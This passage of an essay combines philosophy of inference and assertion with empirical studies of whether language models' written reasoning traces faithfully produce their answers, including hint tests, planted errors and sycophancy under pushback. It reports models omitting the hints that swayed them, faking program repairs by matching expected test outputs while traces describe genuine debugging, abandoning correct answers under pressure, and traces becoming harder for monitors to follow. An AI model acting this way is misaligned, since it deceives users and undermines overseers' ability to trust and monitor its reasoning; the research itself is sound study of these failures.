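*“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, brings together research on whether models' stated reasoning is faithful and philosophical work on inference. According to the talk, most researchers who ask whether a model's written steps are faithful to the computation behind its answer have treated this as a matter of inputs and outputs, while philosophers have looked for an internal connection between evidence and conclusion. In the philosophical tradition, a rational thinker exercises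 a special kind of agency by interpreting the evidence in a certain way and drawing her conclusion because of that interpretation. The talk concludes that this tradition risks over-intellectualizing inference, but that engineers who want systems to judge better how far to trust their own conclusions have practical reasons to study it.

That is a recommendation for future design, not a claim that present models have such agency. It also shows why better scores on reasoning tests can't settle the dispute, since the scores don't measure whether a construal of the evidence led to the answer.

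### Whether a model has anything to reason from

An inference needs premises, and a model that represented nothing would have none. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, relying partly on an experiment with Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained programs called *probes* to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

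A probe might find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, the researchers altered the internal activity so that it represented a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. In another experiment, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model did equally well on those games, so it had not simply memorised sequences.

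Later researchers suggested that the model computed legal moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. This would not undermine the claim that it represents the board. But if each rule covered only one local arrangement of discs, the model would be more like the system that goes from rain to wet streets than one that follows modus ponens. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that handles "A is B" fails with "B is A". This counts against the view that its representations are built like sentences. But they also cite 2025 work by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how a commercial model combined separately stored facts to answer a question.

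Whether models have *beliefs* is harder to say. On most theories, a belief not only represents something but also combines with desires to guide action. Models that write software now make plans and revise them when a test fails, which suggests that they have beliefs and desires. But a slight change in the wording of a prompt can alter a model's behaviour, and its goals come from the user's instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust representations, but leave open whether they have beliefs.

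Not every account of inference needs an answer to that question. People can reason from something they merely suppose, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define bare transitions for thoughts in general. Even a real premise only has to last as long as the inference. If the model represents the savings as £19,000 while deciding the claim, its having no trace of the applicant tomorrow doesn't matter for this purpose. It would matter if rewording the file stopped the representation from influencing the decision.

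### "It only predicts the next word"

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the common argument that a model has no mental states because it only predicts the next word. According to the paper, this argument works only if the predictive explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and is also the better explanation. Explanations at different levels often do not compete, much as Anscombe said of causes and grounds, so anyone who thinks a model's case is different has to explain why.

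The argument that a model can't reason because it is trained only to predict the next word commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Some next-word problems are also reasoning problems, such as completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is…". Knowing the training objective doesn't help predict a model's behaviour either, since the objective is equally consistent with success and failure. The claim that a model can follow an argument is more useful for prediction because it implies, for example, that the model will also manage arguments it has never seen.

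Failures need equally careful interpretation. Models have long been able to answer the riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with people who, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. In both cases a familiar question triggers a familiar answer. Such a mistake shows that association produced that answer, but it doesn't show that the system never infers.

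Their argument removes an obstacle to saying that models reason, but it doesn't show that any model does. They also say that people may provisionally attribute undemanding states such as beliefs to a system that behaves as if it had them. They make an exception for consciousness, because a model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences would produce similar descriptions whether or not it had experiences itself. In this case, the explanation from training does compete with the explanation that the model is conscious.

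The same exception seems to apply to stated reasons, which a model also learns to write from its training text. Its decisions on unfamiliar files are better evidence that it reasoned from the savings, because copying wording would not make the decisions depend on the right facts.

The accounts discussed here require different things, and so call for different evidence:

| Account | What inference requires | What would show that a model meets it |
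|---|---|---|
| Kornblith | Representations that interact because of their content | Altering the internal states that represent the savings or the limit changes the decision accordingly |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, bare transitions | A built-in logical rule that applies to the structure of thoughts | The model makes valid steps and avoids invalid ones with invented terms, and its internal states have the required structure |
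| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, rich transitions | A bare transition that the thinker is disposed to endorse | An internal state representing "therefore", not just a learned phrase, also leads it to endorse the step |
| Strong abduction, as Floridi and colleagues describe it | Comparing explanations and accepting the best | Relevant new evidence changes its choice of explanation, and irrelevant evidence does not |
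| Kempt and Lavie | Solving problems through steps that imitate reasoning | It solves new problems and corrects errors in its own steps |
| The philosophical tradition, as ICML presents it | Construing the evidence and concluding because of that construal | Altering its internal assessment of the evidence, but not the evidence, changes the conclusion; whether this is agency remains disputed |

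## Stating a reason as taking on a commitment

The accounts discussed so far explain inference by something in the reasoner, such as a rule or an impression that the premises support the conclusion. The American philosopher Robert Brandom, who built on Sellars, looks instead at the commitments a speaker takes on by saying something. In his view, giving a reason is a move in a social practice. Like a move in chess, it changes what the speaker and others may do next, and it need not report any process in the speaker's head.

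### A conversation at the counter

Suppose a caseworker tells an applicant that he is not eligible. By asserting this, she undertakes a *commitment*, which means she must defend the claim or give it up if he challenges it. He asks why. To show her *entitlement* to the claim, she makes a second claim, that he has £19,000 in savings and the limit is £16,000. He then shows her a court order under which £5,000 of the money belongs to his daughter and he only looks after it. If so, he has £14,000 of his own. His claim and hers are *incompatible*, because nobody can be entitled to both. She can dispute the order, find another reason or withdraw the refusal, but she can't just repeat her claim.

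*Honest but Wrong* (2026) cites a similar rule from the philosopher John MacFarlane, who holds that a speaker must retract an earlier assertion, even one she made honestly, if it is not true as assessed from her present situation.

The caseworker may also have commitments she hasn't noticed. If money held for a child doesn't count, then a woman she refused last week because of such money was eligible too. Brandom distinguishes the commitments a speaker acknowledges from those that follow from what she has said. He calls keeping track of both *scorekeeping*, and other people do much of it for her. What follows from a claim also depends on what else one accepts. In Brandom's example, "it's red" suggests that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry isn't.

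### Reasons found afterwards

A stated reason can commit the speaker even if she thinks of it only after reaching her conclusion. Muhammad, summarizing Brandom's view in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, says that a reason can "shore up a threatened entitlement". Suppose a caseworker refuses a claim on a hunch and finds the applicant's £19,000 in savings only when the applicant complains. Once she cites the savings to justify the refusal, she has to withdraw it if the bank's figure is wrong, and she must treat the next applicant with £19,000 in the same way. In this sense the savings are now her reason, although they played no part in her decision.

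The prejudiced caseworker could claim the same, which seems to excuse her too easily. But she also says in her letter that the savings led her to refuse, and that is still false. What caused the refusal therefore still matters, and the commitment view adds that once she has cited the savings, the applicant may hold her to that reason.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) has an example that separates reporting a choice from committing to one. A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and to reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks which number it chose, and the model answers 7. This doesn't show that the model had chosen 7 earlier, because the later question changes the text from which the network computes its answer. "I chose 7" may therefore be false as a report, but it could still work as a commitment if the model stuck to 7 for the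 rest of the game.

### One Claude answer under challenge

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, point out that Brandom explains what sentences mean by the norms for using them, not by the speaker's mental states, so researchers can apply his theory to language models without first deciding whether they have minds. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses the same theory to argue that a model's outputs lead people to keep score of commitments, but that the model does not keep score itself. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas says that a speaker claims to be truthful about the world, right by shared norms and sincere about herself. Monti thinks a chatbot lacks the relations to the world, to other people and to an inner life that these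 claims depend on.

Muhammad tried to test this on a single conversation in November 2025, when he asked Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He read four commitments into its short answer: adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, AI companions can give "genuine comfort", they also carry real risks such as dependency, and governments should therefore regulate them rather than ban them.

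He then challenged the answer twice. First he asked Claude to reconsider in stronger moral terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that such targeting exploits lonely people, but said this only strengthened the case for regulation, as with social media. Muhammad objects that Claude did not revise its appeal to free choice, which needs revising if companies manipulate users for profit. Next he stipulated that long-term studies had found that companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude said this would "directly contradict" the benefits it had described, and that the case against a ban would weaken if the harm were severe and widespread. It never said that its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how its view would change but did not change it.

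The evidence for this is thin. Many people think that gambling firms exploit their customers and still prefer regulation to a ban, so the model did not fail by keeping its conclusion in the second answer. The third answer was conditional, but the challenge described imagined studies, so "if the data showed" was a reasonable way to discuss them. A better test would give the model real findings and then ask, a few messages later, whether companions provide comfort.

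Muhammad admits that the test is narrow. He considers the objection that people hedge in the same way, and replies that others can later hold a person to what she said, whereas nothing binds Claude to its earlier answers. That may be true, but three prompts in one conversation can't establish it without repeat runs or human participants for comparison.

### Larger studies of consistency

A speaker who keeps her commitments should stand by her answer against a bad objection and withdraw it when she meets a good one. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how eleven leading models respond to pushback in about 760,000 trials. Each trial presented a question, an answer already given and one scripted line of pushback, which a matched control left out. The models that gave way most when flatly contradicted were not reliably the ones that gave way most when merely challenged.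 On questions with a true answer, one model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without any written working. A simple count of changed answers would not show this difference.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), pushback led the two models to replace 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers with wrong ones, while the same pushback led them to correct only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models and found that this imbalance shrinks as models grow, with the two rates about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Equal rates are still not good, because a model that could tell whether it was right would correct itself far more often than it gave up a correct answer. Higher accuracy does not guarantee stability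 either. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven leading models differed widely in how often counterarguments made them abandon correct answers, even where their accuracy was similar.

Other studies compare what a model says in different contexts. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write logical proofs that a program could check. The models often used faulty steps that they rejected when shown the same steps in isolation. In Brandom's terms, the proof committed the model to a step that it rejected elsewhere. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 answered 77.8% of a set of questions about chakras correctly with no prior conversation, and none of them after a conversation about chakras. Its score on general facts fell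 only from 99% to 95%, so the conversation mainly changed its answers on the topic discussed.

A model can also acknowledge new evidence and then give an answer still shaped by the assumption that the evidence should have replaced, as *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes. This is closer to the fault Muhammad was looking for than anything in his own test. Conversely, a model can avoid contradicting itself by never taking a position, as *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out, so a high consistency score may reflect evasion.

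*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) examined promises made in group chats. If Anna promises Ben a report by Friday, Ben can release her from the promise but Carl can't. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to. Nearly all of them took up a released promise again when a bystander told them to. The errors could be repaired when the system kept a record of its promises and had a rule about who may release them.

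### The testimony gap

These failures might disappear in better models. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) give an argument that doesn't depend on those failures. If Brandom is right, asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible. Most people who have considered the question think that machines can't be responsible for what they do. If both claims are true, machines can't assert anything, and so can't give testimony. Sparrow and Flenady defend the second claim by arguing that we must be able to imagine a responsible agent feeling remorse, and that we recognise remorse through faces and bodies. They say that their argument would work equally well with any other defence of that claim.

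A model has been compared to Brandom's parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, because the squawk reliably goes with red things. But the parrot hasn't claimed anything, and it doesn't understand that something red can't also be green. For a machine's output to count as a claim, a person has to vouch for it. If someone then disputes the output, replying "the machine said so" offers an excuse rather than a justification. The person who vouches need not understand the machine completely. It may be enough that someone with a record of good judgement has watched it perform reliably.

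A machine's output can give us reason to believe something even if nobody has asserted it, as the parrot shows. Suppose an audit finds that 97 in 100 of a model's refusals are correct. An official then has good evidence that the next applicant it refuses is ineligible. The gap Sparrow and Flenady describe is that nobody has to respond when the applicant produces a court order. Their further claim that a machine's output, in itself, gives us no reason to believe anything is too strong.

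### Löhr's dilemma

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr starts from how people describe what chatbots do. They say a chatbot told them when a film starts, or promised to find a better recipe. Telling and promising create obligations to a particular person. If the film started an hour earlier than the chatbot said, someone should owe the user an apology or an excuse, but Löhr argues that often nobody does.

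Several philosophers answer that the chatbot speaks on behalf of its company. Löhr agrees in the case of purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon has let you down. He then imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning in your home. You tell it to turn the oven on at six, it says it will, and you come home to a cold dinner. Amazon had warned you that the device would make mistakes while it learned, and its technicians can find neither a defect nor the reason it failed. Löhr concludes that Amazon owes you nothing for the broken promise. So either the chatbot never promised anything, and we have no words for what it did, or we must widen our notion of responsibility to include chatbots, which is the option he prefers.

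The first option is easier to accept than he suggests. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) offers the term "quasi-assertion" for the output of a system that may have no beliefs or intentions, and Sparrow and Flenady's comparison with a measuring instrument provides another description. The second option is harder to accept. If Alexa owes you an apology, it can easily produce one, but it can't make amends unless someone has given it the means, so calling Alexa "responsible" would not by itself leave you any better off.

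### Nothing to lose

The best reply on behalf of models comes from Brandom's own theory. He thinks a person counts as a good chess player only if the players she regards as good treat her as good too. If such statuses depend on recognition, a community could perhaps grant the status of committed speaker to anything it can correct. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, describes a user who asks what Paris is known for, is told about the Eiffel Tower and explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan town. Leighton counts this as real participation in language.

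Leighton nevertheless denies that models own their commitments, partly because a correction doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Developers could store the correction and supply it every time, but Leighton replies that retrieving a statement isn't the same as treating it as binding. This reply is less convincing if the stored correction reliably governs everything the model later says on the subject. Recognition must also be mutual, however, so a speaker has to accept that some people have the authority to correct her or release her from a commitment. A model that drops a promise whenever anyone tells it to doesn't distinguish those people from bystanders.

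Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, raise a different objection. An assertion exposes a speaker to sanctions only if losing credibility is bad for her. They think language models have no interests, so nothing can be bad for them. A caseworker, by contrast, may lose her colleagues' trust and eventually her job if her reasons keep proving faulty, and that risk is partly why an applicant can rely on what she says.

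A speaker can take on a commitment without having anything to lose. A caseworker on her last day, who no longer cares what anyone thinks of her, still commits herself when she refuses a claim. The applicant can still challenge the refusal after the caseworker has left, because the office has to defend or withdraw it. The applicant needs someone to bear the consequences of a bad reason, but that need not be whoever stated it.

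### Whether a company can hold the commitment

A company has money and a reputation to lose, and it can keep commitments after the employees who made them have gone. Löhr objects that it can't foresee or control each thing its chatbot says. But people can commit themselves to things they don't foresee. If a mother tells a baker that she will pay for whatever her son orders, and he orders a wedding cake, she owes the baker for it even if she didn't expect the order. A benefits office could likewise commit itself to standing behind every reason in its letters. Löhr's example shows that a company doesn't acquire such a commitment automatically, but not that it can't take one on. Whether the law would impose one anyway is a separate question.

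The office could fulfil this undertaking only if it had a record of what the model had told each applicant, staff who could assess an objection, and the power to reverse a decision and similar ones. *Elenchus* (2026) describes a system with a similar division of labour, in which a model points out possible conflicts between a person's claims, but only the conflicts that the person accepts are recorded. An official who signs 400 letters a day without reading them does not accept their contents in this sense. Sparrow and Flenady warn that holding such people responsible may be unjust if they were never in a position to vouch for the claims.

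With proper staffing, the office could check the bank statement and take responsibility for the claim that the applicant's savings exceed the limit. If the letter also says that the savings led to the refusal, it would be harder for the office to take responsibility for that claim, because it would need evidence that the model responded to the savings and not to the applicant's name.

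## Whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer

An office that wants to know whether its model refused a claim because of the applicant's savings might start by reading the reasoning trace the model wrote before the refusal. Researchers test whether such traces produce answers by changing the prompt or the trace and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Two routes from the file to the decision

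The applicant's file can affect the decision through the trace, if the model writes down the savings and that text then leads to the refusal. It can also affect the decision directly, because the file is still in the model's input when it writes the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) writes these two routes as P → C → A and P → A, where P is the prompt, C the trace (or "chain of thought") and A the answer. The paper calls a trace faithful if the information that matters to the answer passes through it, and divides faithfulness into three requirements.

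A trace is *sufficient* if someone who knows it has little doubt about the answer. This means that H(A | C), the uncertainty in bits about the answer A given the trace C, is low. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. A trace that read only "I must consider the rules carefully" would be insufficient.

A trace is *complete* if knowing the prompt as well as the trace adds almost no information about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Suppose a model writes the same trace for two equally large groups of applicants whose files differ only in the name. The trace lists the savings and the limit but adds that some of the money may not count. The model then refuses 95% of one group and 60% of the other. Someone who has read only the trace should expect a refusal 77.5% of the time, which is an uncertainty of 0.77 bits. For someone who also knows the name, the average uncertainty is 0.63 bits.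 The difference, 0.14 bits, is the information about the decision that the name provides and the trace does not.

A trace is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer. Nobody can establish this just by reading traces, because a model might decide from the file alone and still write a sufficient trace. A trace can also be necessary but incomplete, as when the decision depends on both the savings and the name but the trace mentions only the savings.

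Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define faithfulness similarly. A faithful trace identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, but it need not report every calculation. They also want a trace to be sound, though they accept that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 sampled papers on reasoning traces rely on the trace as an account of what the model is doing.

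### Hints, cuts, errors and dots

In the best-known test of completeness, an investigator asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. She then asks the question again, adding a hint that favours a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer changes to C, she attributes the change to the hint and checks whether the trace mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, with subtler hints. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

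The other three tests alter the trace, and Lanham and colleagues used versions of them in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). One cuts the trace short. If the model gives the same answer after three steps of a trace as it does after all eight, it did not need the other five. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) turns this into a score for each trace by stopping it after each step.

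To test the effect of an error, the investigator changes a step, for instance by writing that the limit is £25,000, and lets the model continue from there. If the model still refuses the claim, the altered step did not determine the decision. Lanham and colleagues also reworded traces to check whether the exact wording carried a hidden code that helped the model, and for most tasks they found no sign of one.

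The last method replaces reasoning steps with filler, such as a row of dots. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the content of those steps. The length of the filler matters because each extra token gives the network another round of calculation. A long row of dots removes the words but keeps the extra calculation, while a single "..." removes both. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 study at New York University in which strings of dots worked as well as readable reasoning steps.

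In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to models trained to write long reasoning traces. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

### What a score of 25% measures

Suppose an investigator asks a model 100 questions, each with and without a hint. The hint changes 40 answers to the option it points to, and the traces for 10 of those answers mention its influence. The model's score is 10/40, or 25%. Someone reading the other 30 traces would not learn that the hint had made a difference.

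The score ignores the 60 questions on which the answer did not change to the hinted option. The hint may have had no effect there, or it may have reinforced an answer the model was already going to give. The score also assumes that the hint caused all 40 changes, although any extra sentence might change some answers. If an irrelevant sentence of the same length moved 5 answers to the hinted options, the hint probably caused only about 35 of the changes. If all 10 admissions were among those 35, the score would be 29%. Sampling error is larger than this correction, since 10 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 40%.

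Traces can affect the answers even when the score is low. For example, the hint might have led the model to misread a table, write the misreading into its trace, and choose C as a result. That trace would be incomplete, because it omits the hint, but still necessary to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests for this by replacing each trace that fails the hint test with a single "..." and checking whether the hinted answer changes. If it changed in 18 of the investigator's 30 cases where the trace didn't mention the hint, those 18 traces contributed something to the answer, though perhaps only extra tokens in which to calculate.

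A high score also doesn't show that the traces produced the answers. Suppose the prejudiced caseworker confessed in her letter that she had refused the claim because of the applicant's name. Her letter would now be accurate, but it would have had no more influence on her decision than before. Similarly, a model may accurately write "I'm choosing C because the professor did" even if it would have chosen C without writing that. The 25% therefore measures only how often a reader of the trace would learn of one influence the investigator planted.

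### The hint test on twelve models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint favoured. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the traces as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

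How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. An audit that used only answer-key hints would therefore make traces look more complete than one that used only earlier-answer hints.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. Given these differences, the two figures can't show whether traces have improved.

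Even on identical traces, the result depended on the classification method. Young also used a procedure that first searched each trace for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. This procedure gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For hints about a professor's opinion, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Claude Sonnet 4. The search accepted any trace that mentioned what the professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the trace *relied* on the professor to reach its answer. A trace can mention a cause of the answer without giving it as a reason, as when a model writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argues for C.

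Keyword searches found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what users see. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but a final answer is usually a short summary, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean that some process in the model suppressed the acknowledgement. An applicant who received only the letter would still learn less than an official who could read the trace.

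### Whether planted errors spread

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how far a wrong reasoning step determines what follows. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model then gave a wrong final answer, they counted the error as having spread.

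For Google's Gemma-2-9B, errors spread in 3.9% of continuations on school arithmetic, 22.3% on a broad knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. Its accuracy on these tests was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so errors spread more often on the tests where it did worse. But the kind of error might have explained the difference, because the arithmetic errors were wrong numbers or operations, while the others were false statements in words. Jia and Mu therefore put verbal errors into the school arithmetic, where they spread in only 6.5% of cases, and numerical errors into harder arithmetic, where they spread in 64.5%. This is good evidence that difficulty matters more than the kind of error.

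The size of the effect is less certain. Two people checked a random sample and found that errors had spread in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the study's own labels. The order of the tasks stayed the same, with 15% for the knowledge test and none for school arithmetic. A Llama model of similar size showed the same pattern. A small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 was much less affected by planted errors, and its results followed task difficulty less closely. Jia and Mu tested no model with 70 billion parameters or more, so a task that was hard for the models they tested may be easy for a current model.

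If the result does carry over, the benefits office's model could probably make the right decision in an easy case, such as comparing £19,000 with £16,000, whatever its trace said. The trace would be more likely to affect a difficult case, such as one with a trust fund and two foreign bank accounts, but a mistake in the trace would then also be more likely to end up in the decision.

When an error does not spread, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have read the step and found it wrong. The difference matters because assessing a reason includes being able to reject a bad step. Jia and Mu had a judge model distinguish the two cases, but the result depended heavily on the judge's instructions. The judge classified the error as ignored in 4.0% of the continuations under one version of the instructions and in 89.2% under another. In the disputed cases, the people who checked the sample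 usually thought the model had ignored the error. Counting wrong answers is reliable, but it can't show how often a model that answered correctly had noticed the error.

### One model, three very different scores

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted a whole line of flawed reasoning at the start of the trace and let the model continue. Their 7,186 items cover seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and legal decisions. They count a model as faithful on an item only if it meets two conditions. Its reasoning and answer must agree, both with and without the planted text, unless the model gives a reason for changing position. The planted text must also change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

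Across 12 models, 49.7% of the outputs failed, most of them because the altered output was inconsistent. For example, a model might continue from the false premise that the limit is £25,000 and then refuse the claim anyway, without pointing out the mistake. In mathematics, 28.1% of outputs passed, compared with 70.2% for legal decisions. Han and colleagues think this is because a local error in mathematics must be corrected before the problem can be solved, so models have more occasions to correct one without saying so.

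The second condition is questionable, because a model that points out the planted flaw and keeps its original conclusion fails it. A caseworker who crossed out a colleague's false note in a file and refused the claim as before would also fail, although she had handled the note correctly. Most of the failures were due to incoherence, so this objection does not explain away the result, but the 49.7% does not measure the proportion of ordinary traces that misreport their answers.

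Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the steps that 16 models wrote and counted how often the answer changed. Their results for gpt-oss-120b, which Han and colleagues also tested, are very different from Young's.

| Study | What the investigators did | Result for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Planted a hint and checked whether the trace acknowledged it | Acknowledged in 84.9% of the cases where it changed the answer |
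| Han and colleagues | Planted flawed reasoning and checked for coherence and influence | Faithful in 27.5% of cases |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Deleted one written step at a time | The answer changed 0.3% of the time when judging whether a review was positive, and 10.9% in mathematics |

These figures can all be right, because a model might usually report a hint, often correct a planted mistake without saying so, and hardly ever depend on a single sentence. Deleting one sentence is a particularly weak test of whether the trace as a whole matters, because other sentences may repeat what it said. Kimi K2.5 needed its steps as a group, answering 2% of the mathematics questions correctly without writing any and 96% with them, yet removing a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The dispositional account of basing has the same problem when a caseworker has two sufficient reasons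 for a refusal, since removing either one would not change the decision.

The studies also disagree about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers during training. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that only models trained this way use their steps, citing OpenAI's o4-mini, whose answer changed 87.5% of the time in mathematics. But they class gpt-oss-120b as a general-purpose model, whereas Young lists it as trained with reinforcement learning, which would make it a clear counterexample if Young is right. Han and colleagues make a better comparison because they tested versions of the same model with different training. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the faithfulness of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B from 60.1% to 46.3%, and that of Olmo-3-7B from 61.4% to 50.9%. This is evidence that rewarding correct answers can make a model worse at responding coherently to flawed reasoning,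 but it does not show that the model uses its own steps less, which is what Basu and Chakraborty measured.

A similar difficulty affects measures taken inside the network. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces, and a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. They prevented each network from using its trace when it wrote the answer, and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. They expected Qwen3-8B to depend more on its trace, but its probabilities changed less than the other model's.

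Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is biased. They prefer one that calculates how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the network's representation of each word, because it ranked the two models in the expected order. But they took that order from the hint test, which measures whether a trace mentions an influence, not whether the answer depends on the trace. Qwen3-8B may be better at reporting hints and also less dependent on what it writes. Two models are too few to tell whether that is the explanation or the first measure is biased.

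### Training a better report or a better route

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write more informative reasoning traces. They gave a model a question with a hint, then had a second model read the trace and predict what the first would have answered without the hint. They rewarded traces that led to correct predictions. To earn the reward, a trace has to indicate correctly whether the hint changed the answer.

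They scored the result with √(recall × specificity). Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that a reader of the trace detects, and specificity is the share of other answers that the reader correctly recognizes as not hint-driven. If the model in the invented hint test never wrongly attributed an answer to the hint, its score would be √(0.25 × 1), or 0.5. A model that attributed every answer to the hint would score √(1 × 0), or 0, although it would get full marks on the ordinary hint test.

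The training raised this score by 35 points on a 100-point scale. But when the second model predicted answers to related questions without hints, its accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also did not extend to hints that argued *against* an answer. This suggests that the models learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than whatever had affected them.

Jia and colleagues tried to change how a model reaches its answer, rather than how it reports its reasoning. In one version of their training, the model can't use the prompt directly when it writes the answer, so anything useful in the prompt has to reach the answer through the written reasoning, or trace. They applied this restriction only while updating the weights, not when the model was in use. One task was to repair faulty programs, which a model could fake by listing the outputs that the tests expected. With ordinary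 training, a model could do this while its trace described a genuine search for the bug. After the new training, such shortcuts were more visible in the traces.

With training like Hase and Potts's, an official might learn that a refused applicant's name had influenced the decision, even if the trace itself had no effect. The method of Jia and colleagues would make the decision depend more on the written steps, so an official who corrected a step could expect the correction to affect the decision.

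### What researchers make of the traces

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that writing reasoning traces improves models' answers, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful and much of it can be removed. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares traces to words people mumble to jog their memory. In 2025, his group replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces.

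Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, by contrast, says that the company's model was "reasoning like a human would" when it solved an open problem in geometry. He dismisses some earlier criticisms as the result of a quirk in now-obsolete models. But those criticisms concerned whether models can solve certain puzzles, and a model can solve a puzzle even if its written reasoning did not produce the solution.

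Outsiders can't easily tell whether the written reasoning of the strongest models produces their answers, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces. Basu and Chakraborty could test such models only on the steps the models wrote out for the user. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, says that monitors are substantially less able to follow the model through its traces than they were with GPT-5.6. But OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

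### From influence to inference

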